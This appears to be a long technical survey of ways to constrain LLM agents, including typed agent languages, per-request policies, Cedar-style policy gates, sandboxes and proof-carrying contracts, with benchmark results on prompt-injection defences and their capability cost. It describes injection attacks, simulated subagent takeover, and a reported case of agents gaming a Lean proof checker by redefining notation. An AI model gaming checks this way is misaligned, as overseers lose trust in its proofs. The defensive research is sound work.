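Zhou and colleagues prove that adding agents to a language does not weaken its guarantees. Let traces(e) be the set of all sequences of visible tool calls that a program e can produce. Suppose the host language guarantees some property P for every program of type t:

e has type t ⇒ P(traces(e))

The theorem states that this still holds when e contains calls to agents. The proof replaces each such call with an ordinary function that queries the model, type-checks the reply, and runs it only if it passes. The new program has the same type and traces as the original and is an ordinary program in the host language, so the language's own guarantee applies to it.

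The model's reply may contain further agent calls, which also need replacing. Each call therefore has a limit on how deeply agents can start other agents, and the limit falls by one at every level. A call with a limit of zero returns nothing. This lets the proof work outwards from the innermost calls. The model can be any function from prompts to programs, so the result doesn't depend on how well it was trained.

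The theorem's guarantee depends on the host language and the developer's library. If findPayee had a bug and returned a Payee for every account, all the programs above would still pass the type check. Standard Haskell also contains a few functions that bypass its types, so the agent has to write in Safe Haskell, a subset that leaves them out.

### TACIT and LACUNA: permissions in Scala types

Haskell's types limit the effects of an entire program, but sometimes an agent needs to write files and send messages while keeping one confidential document out of them. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues built TACIT for such cases (*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, 2026). The agent writes code in Scala, and the code can write to a file or use the network only if it has a capability, a value that grants that permission. An experimental feature of the compiler records in each function's type which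 capabilities the function uses.

Confidential text arrives in a wrapper called Classified. The agent can apply a function to the text only if the function's type shows that it uses no capabilities, and the result stays in the wrapper. The agent could therefore have a set of confidential contracts compared and summarized without access to their contents. If the function also wrote the text to an ordinary file, the compiler would reject the program.

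TACIT handles some leaks at run time. An error such as a division by zero could reveal something about the data, and ruling out every such error in advance would be impractical. The system instead catches the error and turns it into an ordinary value, which can go into the wrapper too. The types also can't establish whether the model summarizing the contracts retains them afterwards, so the operator has to ensure that it doesn't. *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) extends the compiler feature so that a function can exclude whole kinds of capability, and includes a Lean proof that the extended type system is sound.

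*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same compiler for a design close to ELBA. An agent call is a gap in a program, which the model fills with Scala code when execution reaches it. The compiler checks the new code as if a programmer had written it there, including which variables and capabilities it can use. In one example, the model has to subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return the new balance as a number. It writes code that subtracts 50 but returns a sentence. The compiler rejects the code before any of it runs, so the balance stays at 100. In a language without this check, the subtraction would already have happened when the error appeared.

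LACUNA can also put an agent inside the Classified wrapper. A model running on the user's own computer reads the contract there and writes code to process it, while the online model that planned the work never receives the text. Zhao and colleagues warn that Scala code can bypass the types by looking up functions by name at run time or by launching other programs, and they recommend a compiler mode that forbids both. The types also don't prevent an agent from calling further agents forever, so LACUNA lets the developer set a maximum depth for these calls.

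### LLMbda: one proof about every program

Garby and colleagues developed LLMbda, a small programming language, in response to the gaps they describe in CaMeL. Every value has a label, and so does the conversation with the model. Once an untrusted email enters the conversation, everything the model writes afterwards counts as untrusted. A program can avoid this by making a temporary copy of the conversation, asking about the email there, and discarding the copy.

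LLMbda checks labels at run time, as CaMeL does, but Garby and colleagues proved in Lean that no program in the language can bypass these checks. Their theorem is a form of non-interference. If two runs of a program differ only in their secret inputs, every public output is equally likely in both. The theorem compares probabilities because a language model's answers are random. It also covers trust, so changing an untrusted email cannot change a trusted output. It does not cover what someone could learn from whether a run finishes. The theorem holds for programs that the model writes during the run, and the proof is about the interpreter that calls the model.

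Strict non-interference would prevent the invoice assistant from paying invoices, because the amount it pays has to depend on an email. LLMbda therefore has an instruction, `endorse`, that declares a value trustworthy. The developer might use it after checking the account against the supplier list. Reviewers can find these exceptions by searching the program for `endorse`, and another theorem shows that endorsing a value does not weaken the protection of secrets. But the proof can't show whether the developer was right to endorse the value.

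### Sapien: a new policy for every request

The designs so far suit an agent whose policy somebody can write in advance. A general assistant is harder to restrict because it should send money when asked to "refund the person who paid me last week" but not when asked to "summarize my inbox". *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write a separate policy for each request. This model normally reads only the user's request and the tool descriptions, to keep attackers from influencing the policy.

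A policy is a regular expression, a pattern that specifies which sequences of tool calls the agent may make. For "Pay my Acme invoice", it would look roughly like this:

```
list_invoices@inv . pay(vendor = "Acme", amount = PREDICATE(on_invoice))
```

The dot means "followed by", and inv stores the result of the first call. The predicate on_invoice is a short Python function that checks whether the proposed amount appears in that result. The policy prevents the agent from paying before it reads the invoices, paying another company, or making up an amount.

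Sapien turns the pattern into a finite automaton and tracks every position in it that fits the calls made so far, along with the stored results. If none of these positions allows the next call, Sapien blocks the call and gives the agent the reason, so it can try something else. Because Sapien doesn't predict later calls, the predicates can be arbitrary Python code, which no checker could fully analyse in advance.

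Some requests, such as "do the tasks on my TODO list", don't specify what the agent will have to do. In this case, the policy allows the agent to fetch the list and leaves a hole for the rest, which Sapien fills with a new policy based on the list. An attacker who can edit the list can also influence the new policy, but Tiffany and colleagues argue that the user chose to delegate to whoever writes the list.

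For questions that code can't answer, such as whether an email summarizes a document faithfully, a predicate can get a yes-or-no answer from a language model. A malicious document might fool this model, but the other rules would still apply, so the email could only go to the recipient that the policy names. The scheme depends more on the model that writes the policy, because if that model misinterprets the request, Sapien enforces the wrong rules.

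| Design | Settled before the agent's code runs | Checked during the run | Left to a model or a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Which steps the plan contains | Labels and the policy for each tool | What an email means |
| Guardians of the Agents | Data flows and contracts for the whole plan | Conditions the verifier can't settle | Whether the contracts are right |
| ELBA | Permitted effects and the origin of protected values | Labels and running totals | Which permitted action to take |
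| TACIT and LACUNA | Which capabilities the code uses, and where confidential data goes | Errors in TACIT, depth of agent calls in LACUNA | Whether to trust the model that reads confidential data |
| LLMbda | Non-interference, proved once for all programs | Labels on every value | When to endorse a value |
| Sapien | Nothing about the agent's later calls | Order and arguments of each call | Writing the policy, and questions of meaning |

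### Policy languages small enough to analyse

Companies that sell agent software have mostly restricted the language that policies are written in and left the agent's own language unrestricted. The best-documented example is Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. AWS uses Cedar in AgentCore, a service for running agents, where a gateway between an agent and its tools blocks every call unless a Cedar policy permits it (*Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*). AWS made this feature generally available in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026).

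A simplified Cedar policy for the invoice assistant could be:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"Pay", resource)
when { context.input.amount <= 2000 &&
       ["A17", "B04"].contains(context.input.account) };
```

Cedar has no loops and stores nothing between requests. Evaluating a policy therefore always finishes, usually in time proportional to its size. More importantly, a program can translate a policy into a logical formula and reason about every possible request at once. AWS uses this in several ways:

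- It detects policies that can never permit anything, for example because someone wrote that a customer must be in both the "Gold" and the "Platinum" tier.
- It finds rules that cancel each other out. If one rule permits refunds under 100 dollars for Gold customers and another forbids refunds under 500 dollars for the same customers, the permission has no effect.
- It compares two versions of a policy. Suppose a discount excludes limited-edition products, and someone changes the exclusion to cover only orders of more than 200. The policy now has an extra condition and looks stricter, but it permits more, including a discounted order of 73 limited-edition items.

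The same analysis helps when a language model drafts a policy from an ordinary description. The system sends any errors it detects back to the model for correction, but it can't check whether a consistent policy is what the office wanted. In the example above, the policy caps each payment at 2,000 euros, but the office wanted a cap on the monthly total.

Cedar alone can't keep that total, because it evaluates each request separately. In late July 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier calls. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that a rule can count earlier events or add up amounts within a period. An example rule in AWS's documentation permits a transfer only to an account whose balance the agent has looked up in the past hour.

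A rule about past actions can fail if it counts the wrong events. Suppose an agent requests three transfers of 2,000 dollars at the same moment, with a cap of 5,000. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has completed yet, while a rule that adds up requests blocks the third. Rules about the past can also express more than Cedar can, but Cedar's analysis tools don't work on them. AWS said it created a separate language for this reason, so that customers who need only Cedar keep the analysis.

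Dogwood did not yet support calendar periods, such as months, when AWS released it. The office could instead apply its cap to the previous 31 days, if the stored history goes back that far. This check would be sound, because it always counts at least as much as the assistant has spent in the current month. But it would be incomplete, because a large payment on 30 June could block a permissible one on 2 July.

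Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) announced a tool that uses Z3, an SMT solver, to prove properties of expressions in CEL, a language that Google's software uses for policies. Google is concerned that an AI agent may write a policy that passes all the existing tests but fails on other inputs. AWS's Trusted Remote Execution restricts the action language as well as the policy language. According to *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution*, an agent or a person writes a script in Rhai, a small language that has no access of its own to the computer. The script can read a log file or restart a service only through operations that the system provides, and a Cedar policy has to authorize each operation. This lets an agent do much less than the shell that coding agents normally have.

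NVIDIA's OpenShell lets the agent run ordinary programs but confines them to a sandbox. The operating system's kernel restricts which files they can reach, and a separate supervisor checks their network requests. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, the supervisor can let an agent read from an online service but not write to it. The supervisor also keeps the real passwords outside the sandbox and inserts them only into requests that pass its checks.

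OpenShell's policy prover checks the policy, not the agent. An operator sets an outer boundary, and the prover either proves that the policy's permissions stay within it or gives an example of a permitted action that falls outside it. This is useful when policies change often. OpenShell can propose new rules, such as permission to update the files in one folder of a code repository, and NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* tells developers to approve a rule only if it matches the access they intend to grant. The proof covers the permissions in NVIDIA's model of the system, and an agent with permission to change a file can still write the wrong thing in it.

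## Can an agent be required to prove that each action is safe?

Cedar and ELBA limit what people or agents can write so that a checker can always decide without help. The Airlock, the gate in Ciliberto and colleagues' Proof-Carrying Contracts, instead requires a proof with every tool call, so it can enforce any precise rule. Necula and Lee's kernel similarly required a proof with every program.

### Leaving the search to the agent

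Suppose the payment tool accepts a small program, so that the invoice assistant can pay a whole mailbox of invoices in one call. The monthly total must stay within 2,000 euros whatever the emails contain. By Rice's theorem, no gate can decide for every program whether it will respect this cap. But the assistant only has to prove this for the program it has just written. If that program compares the new total with the cap before each payment, the proof is short, because the total starts within the cap and no payment can take it over.

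Ciliberto and colleagues prove that when the safety of a call is undecidable, a sound gate that decides for itself must reject some safe calls. But a gate that keeps a running total can enforce a cap on single payments exactly. Proofs become useful when no simple gate can decide the rule.

### What a contract contains

A contract describes the relevant part of the world as a state. For the invoice assistant, the state would include the amount spent, the list of approved suppliers and the time. A constraint C defines the permitted states. A function called View determines which parts of the state the agent can see. The contract also lists the agent's tools, provides a control tool that only the Airlock can use, and defines when the contract is active.

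Each tool has a model D(i, σ, σ′), which is true if a call with input i that starts in state σ may pass through state σ′. The model must include states in the middle of a call and changes that the call doesn't cause, such as a direct debit that clears at the same time. It may include states that never occur, as long as it includes every state that can.

The parties therefore write down what must stay true, and the Airlock computes the conditions each call must satisfy. By contrast, the author of an ordinary permission policy has to foresee every situation in which a permitted action could do harm.

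### The proof obligation

Let v be what the agent currently sees. Before it can make a call with input i, it has to prove the following statement:

```
for every active state σ with View(σ) = v and C(σ):
    (1) D(i, σ, σ′) holds for at least one state σ′
    (2) D(i, σ, σ′) ⇒ C(σ′) for every state σ′
```

Line 2 requires every state that the call may pass through to be permitted. Line 1 is needed because a model can rule out a call by listing no states for it, and the office could use this to exclude payments to unapproved suppliers. With line 2 alone, such a payment would pass because there would be no σ′ to test.

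Suppose the assistant has spent 1,700 of its 2,000 euros, and the bank may add a fee of up to 1% to each payment. For a payment of *a* euros, the model allows any total from 1,700 to 1,700 + 1.01*a*.

| Payment (euros) | Highest possible total (euros) | Can the agent prove it safe? |
|---|---|---|
| 280 | 1,700 + 282.80 = 1,982.80 | Yes |
| 297 | 1,700 + 299.97 = 1,999.97 | Yes |
| 300 | 1,700 + 303.00 = 2,003.00 | No |

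The Airlock blocks the payment of 300 euros even if the bank would have charged no fee. The office could add a tool to get a binding fee quote from the bank. If the quoted fee were zero, the total could not exceed 2,000 under the model, and the assistant could prove the payment safe.

Hiding information from the agent also makes proofs harder. Suppose the assistant sees the total only to the nearest hundred. "1,700" could then mean 1,749.99, and a payment of 280 euros could bring the total to 2,032.79. The proof has to cover every state that matches what the agent sees, so the assistant could no longer make this payment.

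### The Airlock and the control step

The Airlock publishes numbered views of the state. Each request from the agent includes a proof and specifies a tool, the tool's input and the view the agent relied on. The Airlock writes the statement to be proved, because an agent that supplied its own could choose an easier one. A proof assistant such as Lean lets users define new notation, so an agent could also redefine the symbols to make the statement mean "true". Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case in which agents exploited a Lean submission system this way. The Airlock can avoid this problem by building the statement directly in the checker's internal language.

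If the proof is correct, the Airlock makes exactly that call, once. Otherwise nothing runs, and the agent receives an error message and can try again.

Because the world keeps changing while the agent looks for a proof, the Airlock runs its control tool repeatedly between calls. Each control step either waits briefly, corrects a problem or closes the contract.

One of the paper's examples is an agent that runs cloud computing jobs on a fixed budget. Say the budget is 2,000 euros, the jobs cost up to 1 euro a minute, and stopping them takes up to five minutes. The constraint must then reserve 5 euros for the shutdown. If the bill is 1,992 euros, waiting five minutes could raise it to 1,997, and the shutdown could then raise it to 2,002. The control step must therefore stop the jobs now, which keeps the bill to 1,997 at most.

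Control steps can also make a view out of date before the call starts. Each request therefore includes a limit on how many control steps may pass before then, and its proof must cover everything that could change during those steps. Suppose payments may start only before 17:00, and a control step takes at most 30 seconds. At 16:58 the assistant can prove that a payment is safe after up to three steps, because it will start by 16:59:30. With a limit of five steps, the payment might start at 17:00:30, so the assistant cannot prove that it is safe.

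### What the theorems guarantee

The central theorem is that the constraint holds at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever requests and supposed proofs the agent submits. The proof is by induction. The control tool starts the contract only in a permitted state. Each later operation begins in a permitted state and stays within the constraint, either because the Airlock accepted a proof for that call or because the parties proved in advance that the control tool is safe. The theorem still holds if a fraudster takes over the assistant and changes which requests it submits.

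The theorems rest on seven assumptions:

| Assumption | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Sound checking | The checker accepts only proofs of true statements. |
| Coverage | The tool models include every state that can occur during a call. |
| Control | The control tool starts the contract in a permitted state and keeps it in one. |
| Execution integrity | The Airlock follows its procedure and makes the same call that the proof covers. |
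| Fidelity | The recorded state remains a correct description of the world. |
| Adequacy | If the recorded state satisfies the constraint, the world is safe in the sense the parties specified. |
| Isolation | The agent can affect the world only through the Airlock. |

The first four are enough to guarantee that the state obeys the constraint. Fidelity and adequacy extend the guarantee to the world, for example from the office's ledger to the money that leaves its account. Neither holds automatically, and a badly written contract or tool model can make a correct proof worthless.

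If agents are isolated, the same tool models work for all of them. If the assistant also had the office's bank password, the models would have to allow for any payment it might make at any time. No call could then be proved safe, so the Airlock would refuse every one. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore suggest running the agent in a sandbox whose only network connection, if any, is to the company that provides its model.

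Another theorem covers payment for finished work. In the family trip example, the family deposits 300 euros with the Airlock before the travel agency's agent starts. The agent can claim the money by proving that it has booked hotels for three nights and obtained a visa, and the family cannot withhold the payment. If the agent hasn't done this within 30 days, the Airlock starts a refund. But the theorems do not guarantee that an agent will complete any task, or that the bank will complete a transfer.

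Ciliberto and colleagues have published definitions, machine-checked proofs in Lean, and an implementation. Their paper refers readers to the code repository for a list of the theorems the Lean proofs cover. They have not measured how well an agent works under a contract. The paper's sample session, in which the travel agency's agent tries to book a partner hotel without an approved rating, is an illustration with simplified proofs. The researchers propose an evaluation that would measure whether contracts capture the intended task, whether agents find proofs in time, and what the completed work costs. It would report completed tasks alongside violations and rejected calls, because a system that rejects everything would otherwise look perfectly safe.

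### Proofs for classical plans

Researchers had already attached proofs to the output of classical planners, an older kind of AI. A classical planner receives a formal description of the possible actions and searches for a sequence that leads from a starting state to a goal. *Proof-carrying plans* (Schwaab, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2019) represented such plans as functions in Agda, a programming language that is also a proof assistant. A plan passes Agda's type check only if it solves the stated problem.

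In *Proof-Carrying Plans*, Hill, Komendantskaya and Petrick (2020) developed a new logic for the same purpose and generated the proofs automatically. For example, to put block a on block b, a robot has to pick up block a and then put it down on block b. The proof shows that the robot's hand is empty before the first action, that the robot is holding block a before the second, and that block a ends up on block b.

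The tested plans had 9 to 24 actions. Generating a proof took less than a tenth of a second, but checking it took between 10 and 42 seconds. Checking a proof is usually faster than generating one. The order was reversed here because the planner had already done the search and the generated proofs were needlessly long. The proof for a 24-action delivery plan had nearly 900 steps, 838 of which only carried unchanged facts forward.

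The proofs also exposed an ambiguity in the standard planning language. If a plan moves a car from the museum to the museum, the move's effects are both that the car is at the museum and that it isn't. Some planners then treat the car as being there, and others don't. Hill and colleagues' system rejects the plan.

A planner can prove its whole plan in advance because it assumes that nothing else changes the world. The invoice assistant can't make that assumption, so Proof-Carrying Contracts requires a proof of one call at a time.

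### Gates that produce their own evidence

Several other systems from 2026 check an agent's actions formally, but the gate or the surrounding software, rather than the agent, has to justify them. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes using an AI system to translate financial rules into Lean. A gateway then turns each proposed trade into a logical statement and tries to prove it, so the rules must be simple enough for the gateway to handle automatically and quickly. The design labels a blocked trade "refuted", although failing to find a proof doesn't show that the trade breaks a rule. The paper's headline speed of five microseconds per check comes from Amazon's tests of Cedar, not from tests of trading agents.

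*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines each tool call just before it runs, because reviewing tools in advance can miss dangerous instructions. Two email tools may have identical code, while the written instructions for one include a direction to copy a password into the message. A reviewer who looks only at the code and interface can't tell them apart, so neither tool is safe to use without further checks.

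PACE checks whether secret data or untrusted text could lead to an unsafe effect, and whether the user's request authorizes the effects of the call. The host software builds certificates for both answers, and separate verifiers recompute them. On eight benchmarks with three model families, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14. Scores on ordinary tasks fell by at most three percentage points. However, the full guarantee applies to a stricter configuration than the one tested. The tested version could restore a call that the first check had blocked if the second check approved it.

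*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) uses Lean to check the structured steps around a language model. Before an agent acts, Lean has to confirm that the action's preconditions hold. In a test with a small file system, this check blocked 67% of the unsafe actions that the experimenter had injected and no legitimate actions. A list of forbidden patterns blocked 28% of the unsafe actions. The Lean check fell short of its 95% target because the preconditions were incomplete, although Lean checked them correctly. The log showed which ones needed extending.

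### Records that borrow the name

"Proof" can also mean documentary evidence. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) describes a certificate that contains a standardized description of the action, receipts from the software that ran it, any human approvals, and enough information to replay the decision. If the invoice assistant paid a supplier, an auditor could find out who had approved the payment and under which rule, but the certificate would not logically prove that the payment stayed within the cap. Some of the systems that Wang covers report an action only after it has happened, so a certificate can exist for an action that nobody had a chance to stop.

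*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) combines a proof with a record. An AI system that calculates someone's tax, for example, would supply a proof that the result follows from the signed documents and the published rules. Before acting on the result, the user would check the proof and enter a cryptographic commitment to it in a permanent ledger, so that an auditor could later confirm what the user had relied on. The method covers only decidable rules and does not establish that the input documents are genuine.

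### Where the work goes

Proof-Carrying Contracts makes the agent responsible for justifying each call. The budget proofs above are simple arithmetic that Lean can do automatically. Harder rules may require a long search, and Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may not find a proof before its request expires. Allowing more control steps gives the agent more time, but the proof then has to cover more possible changes. AI models have become good at writing proofs, but a proof that takes four days would come too late for an invoice due the same day.

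Some safe calls will never run because the agent can't prove they are safe. A model may include a fee that the bank never charges, the agent may lack information that would settle the question, or the proof may be too hard to find. In each case the task doesn't get done, but the office's money stays within the agreed limits.

Someone also has to write the tool models, which is much harder than listing the tools. If a payment request times out, for example, the bank may still carry it out. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore have the Airlock enter the maximum charge in a ledger before it contacts the bank. The Airlock never lowers an entry, and it reuses the same reference number when it retries so that the bank doesn't pay twice. The bank must never charge more than the maximum. This is safe but leaves a little money unusable. After a payment of 280 euros with an actual fee of 1 euro, the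 ledger would show 1,982.80 euros instead of 1,981, and the assistant could not spend the 1.80 euro difference.

Hotel bookings need a different model. If a hotel confirms a room and later cancels, the record of the confirmation remains true, but a record that the room is still available becomes false. If the agent's payment depends on the room, the model has to include how long a confirmation is binding.

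To avoid repeating this work for every contract, Ciliberto and colleagues propose reusable modules, each containing a tool, its model and the proofs about it. Developers could combine a payment module with a booking module after checking that neither interferes with the other. An office would then mainly have to state its own limits, just as most Java programmers never deal with the type tables their compilers produce. The paper works through modules for payments, bookings and a mailbox, but gives no figures for how much labour it takes to model a real office's tools.

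## How much capability do the restrictions cost?

Researchers have measured how many tasks an agent still completes under ELBA, CaMeL and several related designs. Some of these agents fail most of the tasks they could otherwise do, and a few fail none of them.

### The parts of the capability tax

The capability tax, or whatever a user loses by accepting a restriction, has several parts. A count of completed tasks captures only the first two:

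- The architecture can make a task harder even if no rule forbids it. CaMeL's planning model, for example, has to write its plan without seeing the emails.
- The policy can forbid a step that the task needs.
- Retries, extra model calls and waiting for a person's approval take time and money.
- Developers have to write policies, label data and describe tools.
- An office may never give a restricted agent some tasks because it lacks the tools for them, so they don't appear in any failure count.

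Researchers can separate the first two parts by running the same agent with its policy checks on and off. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) did this in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* with FIDES, a CaMeL-like design whose planner chooses one step at a time. They ran it with GPT-4o, now an old model, on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks in which an attacker can plant instructions in the data. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with no attack. The last column is the share of tasks in which the right steps depend on untrusted text, such as "create a calendar event if one of these emails asks for a meeting".

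| Tasks | Ordinary agent | FIDES, policies off | FIDES, policies on | Steps depend on untrusted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and files | 75.0 | 63.5 | 59.0 | 5.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 50.0 | 41.0 | 10.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 65.0 | 52.5 | 43.8 |
| Slack (workplace messaging) | 93.3 | 63.8 | 47.6 | 42.9 |

In banking, the architecture lowered performance by 33.8 percentage points and the policies lowered it by another 12.5. The total loss was largest in the two groups where many tasks depended on untrusted text. CaMeL's original results date from the same period. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) puts the loss from the 2025 versions of CaMeL and FIDES at up to 30% across AgentDojo.

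### ELBA and CaMeL with newer models

Zhou and colleagues ran ELBA and CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks with four 2026 models. Under ELBA's policy, a model that reads untrusted data keeps only as much authority as the data's source has. The table shows how many tasks each system completed when not under attack.

| Model | ELBA, policies off | ELBA, policies on | CaMeL, policies off | CaMeL, policies on |
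|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 18 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 16 | 9 | 16 | 6 |
| GPT 5.4 | 16 | 10 | 17 | 5 |
| Sonnet 5 | 14 | 8 | 13 | 4 |
| All four, out of 84 | 64 | 37 | 61 | 20 |

When the policies were turned on, ELBA's completion rate fell from 76% to 44%, a relative drop of 42%. CaMeL's fell from 73% to 24%, a relative drop of 67%. The two systems enforce different policies, so the gap between them does not come from the architecture alone. The gap is also uncertain for individual models because there were only 21 tasks, though ELBA's completion rate was still higher than CaMeL's in a larger set of runs that included attacks. The experiment did not include an ordinary agent, so it measures the capability lost to the policies but not to the architecture.

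### What the policies bought

The same experiments produced a result that makes this loss of capability harder to justify. AgentDojo combines the 21 tasks with five attacker goals to make 105 standard attacks. Every model resisted all 105 in both systems, even with the policies off.

Zhou and colleagues therefore built a harsher test, in which they assumed the attack on a subagent had succeeded. Whenever ELBA passed injected text to a subagent, their modified software removed the user's instructions and left the attacker's text as the whole prompt. They ran each of the 105 combinations seven times, for 735 runs per model.

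| Model | Tasks completed, off → on | Loss in points | Share of completed tasks lost | Injections resisted, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 523 → 351 | 23.4 | 33% | 425 → 735 |
| Opus 4.8 | 557 → 312 | 33.3 | 44% | 460 → 735 |
| GPT 5.4 | 558 → 338 | 29.9 | 39% | 621 → 735 |
| Sonnet 5 | 494 → 294 | 27.2 | 40% | 540 → 735 |

With Opus 4.7, the policies stopped 310 injections but reduced the number of completed tasks by 172. With GPT 5.4, they stopped only 114 injections and reduced completed tasks by 220. These figures measure the policies' benefits and drawbacks once an attacker controls a subagent, but not how often that happens.

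Garby and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. They excluded attacks that needed a tool the agent's plan would never call, since the architecture stops most of those by itself. With the policies off, CaMeL resisted all 141 remaining attacks when running on GPT-5.2 and 138 when running on MiMo-v2.5. Turning the policies on stopped the three attacks that had succeeded with MiMo, but completed ordinary runs fell from 32 to 18 out of 48 with GPT-5.2, and from 34 to 18 with MiMo.

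Standard attacks are a weak test because a real attacker can keep adjusting the text until it works. Zhou and colleagues note that OpenAI's own automated attacker, GPT-Red, consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences. In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) tried ten attacks they considered hard on two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten and completed all ten tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 failed twice, each time by sending a sales report to someone whose address resembled a colleague's.

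Whether the policies are worth using therefore depends on how often attacks succeed and how much damage they do. Suppose each task the invoice assistant completes saves the office 2 euros of labour, a successful attack costs 2,000 euros, and one task in 1,000 contains an injection that takes over a subagent. Averaged over the four models, ELBA's policies would cost 0.32 × 2 = 0.64 euros per task. About 30% of the injections in the harsher test succeeded without policies, so the policies would prevent an expected loss of 0.001 × 0.30 × 2,000 = 0.60 euros per task, and the office would roughly break even. The policies would clearly be worth having if one attack could cost 200,000 euros, but not if injections almost never succeeded.

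### Choosing a less costly policy

Much of the capability loss comes from a particular kind of rule. For *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) built FORGE, a monitor that checks each tool call against rules written in Datalog. They used it to enforce two policies on the same GPT-4o agent. Both with and without FORGE, the agent had a simple defence that repeats the user's request after every batch of tool results.

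| Protection | Tasks completed without attack | Attacks that succeeded | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 83.7% | 14.1% | 5.9 seconds |
| With FIDES's information-flow policy | 33.2% | 0.6% | 10.2 seconds |
| With a provenance policy | 62.5% | 0.9% | 7.7 seconds |

The information-flow policy blocks consequential actions once the agent has read untrusted text. The provenance policy instead checks, for each action, whether the user requested that effect and whether the target came from an acceptable source. It could therefore let the invoice assistant pay an approved supplier even after reading an email. Switching to the provenance policy recovered 29 points with almost no loss of security.

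Palumbo and colleagues also tested a much simpler defence, in which a language model picks the tools the request seems to need and the agent gets only those. It kept 73.4% of tasks and let 3.1% of attacks through. An office that didn't need a guarantee might reasonably prefer it.

### Telling the agent about the rules

Kolluri and colleagues left FIDES's policies unchanged and improved the planning. In most earlier designs, the planning model wasn't given the policies, so it unknowingly attempted actions that violated them. Their agent, Prudentia, is told which rules apply to each tool and must explain why it needs untrusted text before reading it. It can also ask the user to endorse a document. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions separately.

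They also argue that earlier comparisons were unfair. Those studies counted a restricted agent's task as complete only if it needed no human approval, but let the ordinary agent act as though a person had approved everything. In practice, products such as GitHub Copilot ask the user before taking consequential actions. The next table separates the two cases, again on AgentDojo without attacks.

| Model | Ordinary agent, unlimited approvals | Ordinary agent, no approvals | Prudentia, unlimited approvals | Prudentia, no approvals |
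|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.2% | 28.0% | 61.4% | 42.5% |
| o3-mini | 62.5% | 24.3% | 69.8% | 59.1% |
| o4-mini | 70.1% | 32.8% | 73.2% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 72.3% | 35.1% | 80.0% | 72.7% |

With GPT-5, Prudentia completed as many tasks on its own as the ordinary agent did with a person approving every consequential action. On these tasks, the restriction no longer reduced the completion rate, even compared with letting the ordinary agent run unsupervised. The policies still lowered Prudentia's completion rate by about seven points compared with what it could do if someone answered its requests for approval.

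Prudentia used more computation than an agent with policy checks alone. With GPT-4o, the average cost of a banking task rose from 0.4 cents to 3.9 cents. With o4-mini, the number of turns in the agent's loop rose from 2.6 to 7.9. The added expense is only a few cents per task, but the extra turns make the user wait longer. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce this overhead.

Garby and colleagues recovered tasks by letting their agent, Randori, make exceptions to its restrictions. Randori, which is written in LLMbda, rehearses its program on a simulated copy of the bank account before running it for real. The program may endorse particular pieces of untrusted data, but the model has to write those endorsements before it sees any real data. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of the 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Prohibiting endorsement reduced the number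 of completed runs from 36 to 30 with Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5.

These exceptions also weaken security. Of 1,296 attacked runs, the attack succeeded in two, both on a task where the user told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents, and the agent had endorsed them. Randori also enforces only a subset of CaMeL's policies, so better planning can't be the only reason for its higher score.

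### Agents that work through a screen

The losses are greater for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. A tool named pay always makes a payment, but the effect of a click depends on what is under the cursor. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL by having the planner prepare for everything that might appear on the screen. The average plan contained 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches for a CaMeL plan on AgentDojo.

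Foerster and colleagues report that this design keeps up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. The figure is generous because it covers only 109 tasks that an unprotected agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved, and it counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. The protected agent solved 28% of these tasks on the first attempt. The experiment left out CaMeL's policies on data, so all of this loss comes from the architecture. The design used 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for) as the unprotected agent. A version modelled on FIDES, which calls the planner at every step, used 29.6 times as many.

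Seip and colleagues' system, SA-CUA, shows the planner the screen but masks everything that an outsider could have written. The agent can use a value from a masked area only after confirming it against an independent source, such as the user's contact list. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with GPT-5.6-Luna as the planner. CaMeL-CUA is Foerster and colleagues' design, which Seip and colleagues reran in their own setup.

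| Tasks | Unprotected | CaMeL-CUA | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 from OSWorld, no attack | 58.3 | 8.3 | 38.9 |
| 99 on websites, no attack | 91.9 | 19.2 | 49.5 |
| 65 with an attack presented as part of the job | 98.5 | 27.7 | 81.5 |
| 78 with a false value in place of the right one | 60.3 | 29.5 | 69.2 |

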